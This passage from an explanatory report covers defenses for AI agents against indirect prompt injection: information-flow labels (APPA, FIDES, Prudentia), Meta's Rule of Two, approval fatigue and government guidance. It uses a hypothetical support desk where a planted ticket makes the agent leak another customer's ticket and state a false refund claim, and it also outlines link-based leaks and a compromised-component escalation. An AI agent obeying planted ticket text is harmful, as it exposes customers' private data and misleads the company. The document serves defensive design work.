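How well these designs work also depends heavily on how a company adapts them. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, tested Progent and a simplified gate based on CaMeL on agents that run shell commands. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of an undefended agent. Progent also cut the share of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured, whereas it had barely reduced task completion in Wen and colleagues' test. The gate copied only part of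 CaMeL, so the result doesn't refute the full design, but it shows that a company can install a "CaMeL-style" defense and get little protection.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels can only get stricter as data accumulates. Suppose Marek types a question that involves no ticket, the search returns five passages, and each passage has an independent 20% chance of being untrusted. The chance that the context stays trusted is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At Larkfield the share of untrusted passages would probably be much higher, because so many articles quote tickets. A strict system would soon treat nearly every job as untrusted, and employees would look for a way to switch it off.

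In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove that once the labels block the agent from sending something, further reading cannot unblock it. Their system therefore offers other ways to proceed. An approved program can remove the private details from the data, or a person or a preset rule can authorize one exact call without changing any labels. The agent can also start a temporary branch that reads the untrusted text and returns only a value from a fixed list, so the main agent never reads the text and its labels stay the same.

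APPA checks each call against the labels the call would produce, so it catches a single tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A check of the labels beforehand would miss this. In 1,320 test episodes with APPA, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. The corresponding author works for Archestra, a vendor in this area. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a misled branch can still return an allowed but false value, so a company has to decide for each field whether to trust the value.

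A person can also vouch for the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, added this option to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. In their example, a user who checks an email listing ten tasks and marks it as trusted makes one decision instead of approving ten actions. At Larkfield, Marek could do the same with a long ticket. But if he missed one bad line, or the line was invisible on his screen, the agent could act on it with no further check.

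### The Rule of Two

Some companies will find labels too complicated and want a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and advises giving an unsupervised agent at most two of them in one session.

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also includes changes such as refunds and deletions. Marek's agent has all three properties, so Larkfield would have to remove one or have a person supervise it. Without A, the agent could use only text from trusted authors, which rules out tickets. Without B, it could sort tickets by topic but not look up anyone's account. Without C, it could read everything and write drafts for Marek to send. The last option suits a support desk best,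 though Marek would have to read every draft.

An agent can change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal records. Larkfield would have to make that switch permanent for the session. It would also have to clear the agent's memory between sessions, since saved notes can carry untrusted text.

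Meta also describes narrower limits on property C. Under these limits, an agent can open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself, which would have stopped the Rovo leak. It can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Together with blocks on unapproved links and outside images, these limits would block most of the routes that researchers have used. They would not stop the theft through the reply to ticket 4131, because that reply is supposed to go to the attacker. Preventing that theft requires limiting what the agent may read or what data the reply may contain.

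Meta says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The false refund claim is an example, though it may be serious for a company that has to honor it.

### Human approval

Most of these designs ask a person to decide when a rule blocks something useful, which can lead to approval fatigue. If Marek has to review 200 actions a day and one is hostile, approving is right 199 times, and he will soon do it without reading. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways its rule can fail.

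Kolluri and colleagues reply that labels reduce the number of approval requests, because the software has to ask only when it can't establish that an action is safe. They counted the approvals that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini would need on the AgentDojo tasks those agents completed. An agent that asked before every action with consequences needed 48.2 on average. Adding labels and rules to the same agent cut this to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. Prudentia, which gives its planning model the rules to help it avoid breaking them, needed about 17. The gap was wider with the newer o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks.

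No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the blocked actions and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop the rest. People would probably pay more attention to each approval request if they received fewer of them, but the study didn't measure that.

The same counts help answer a second objection, that a company buys an agent to save work and then has to supervise it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies unfairly compared protected agents, which had to finish without help, with unprotected agents that in practice would stop for approval many times. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks before any tool call that does more than read. When no agent could ask for approval, the ordinary o3-mini agent finished 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

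This argument is strongest where a company already requires approval. Larkfield currently sends replies immediately, so any new approval step would slow its service. Ines got her answer within a minute, but if each reply had to wait for Marek, she might not hear until the next morning. Larkfield could limit the delay by automatically sending answers that draw only on the customer's own ticket and account and on approved articles.

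Approval also works better when Marek can see why it is needed. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data. The screen could warn Marek that the reply to ticket 4131 draws on ticket 4127, which belongs to another customer, instead of only asking whether to send the reply. He would then have a good chance of catching a theft he would probably miss from the wording alone. Ordinary code has to produce that warning, since a misled model might describe the reply as routine.

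### Official guidance

Official advice now assumes that models can be misled and concentrates on limiting the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out Marek's agent, which reads customers' records and can issue refunds.

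In one of the guide's scenarios, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. An attacker takes over an outside scheduling component that has too much access. Because the agent relies on permission decisions saved from an earlier check, the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guide recommends checking authorization at every request and dividing work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which resembles the separation of reading from planning. It also recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. These measures would also help against planted instructions, although the attack in this scenario starts with a compromised component.

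The directorate's more specific September manual recommends limiting tools to the rights of the user and the task, and giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's. Larkfield's audit log would then show that the agent, not Marek, opened ticket 4127. The manual also recommends logging all tool calls centrally and requiring human approval before sensitive or high-impact actions.

Another of its controls is that outside content should stay untrusted even after validation and cleaning. Under that advice, Larkfield couldn't treat a ticket as safe just because a filter had removed the suspicious sentences. The control leaves open whether a person may vouch for a ticket, as Prudentia allows. If nobody may, an agent that handles customer requests will need approval for almost every important action.

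Industry guidance makes similar recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, makes companies that deploy agents responsible for controls such as sandboxing and least privilege, and developers responsible for continuing work on prompt injection and poisoned memory. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. For ticket 4131, checking only that the agent is acting for Marek would give the wrong answer. Larkfield also has to check whether the job he started gives the agent any reason to open Ines's ticket.
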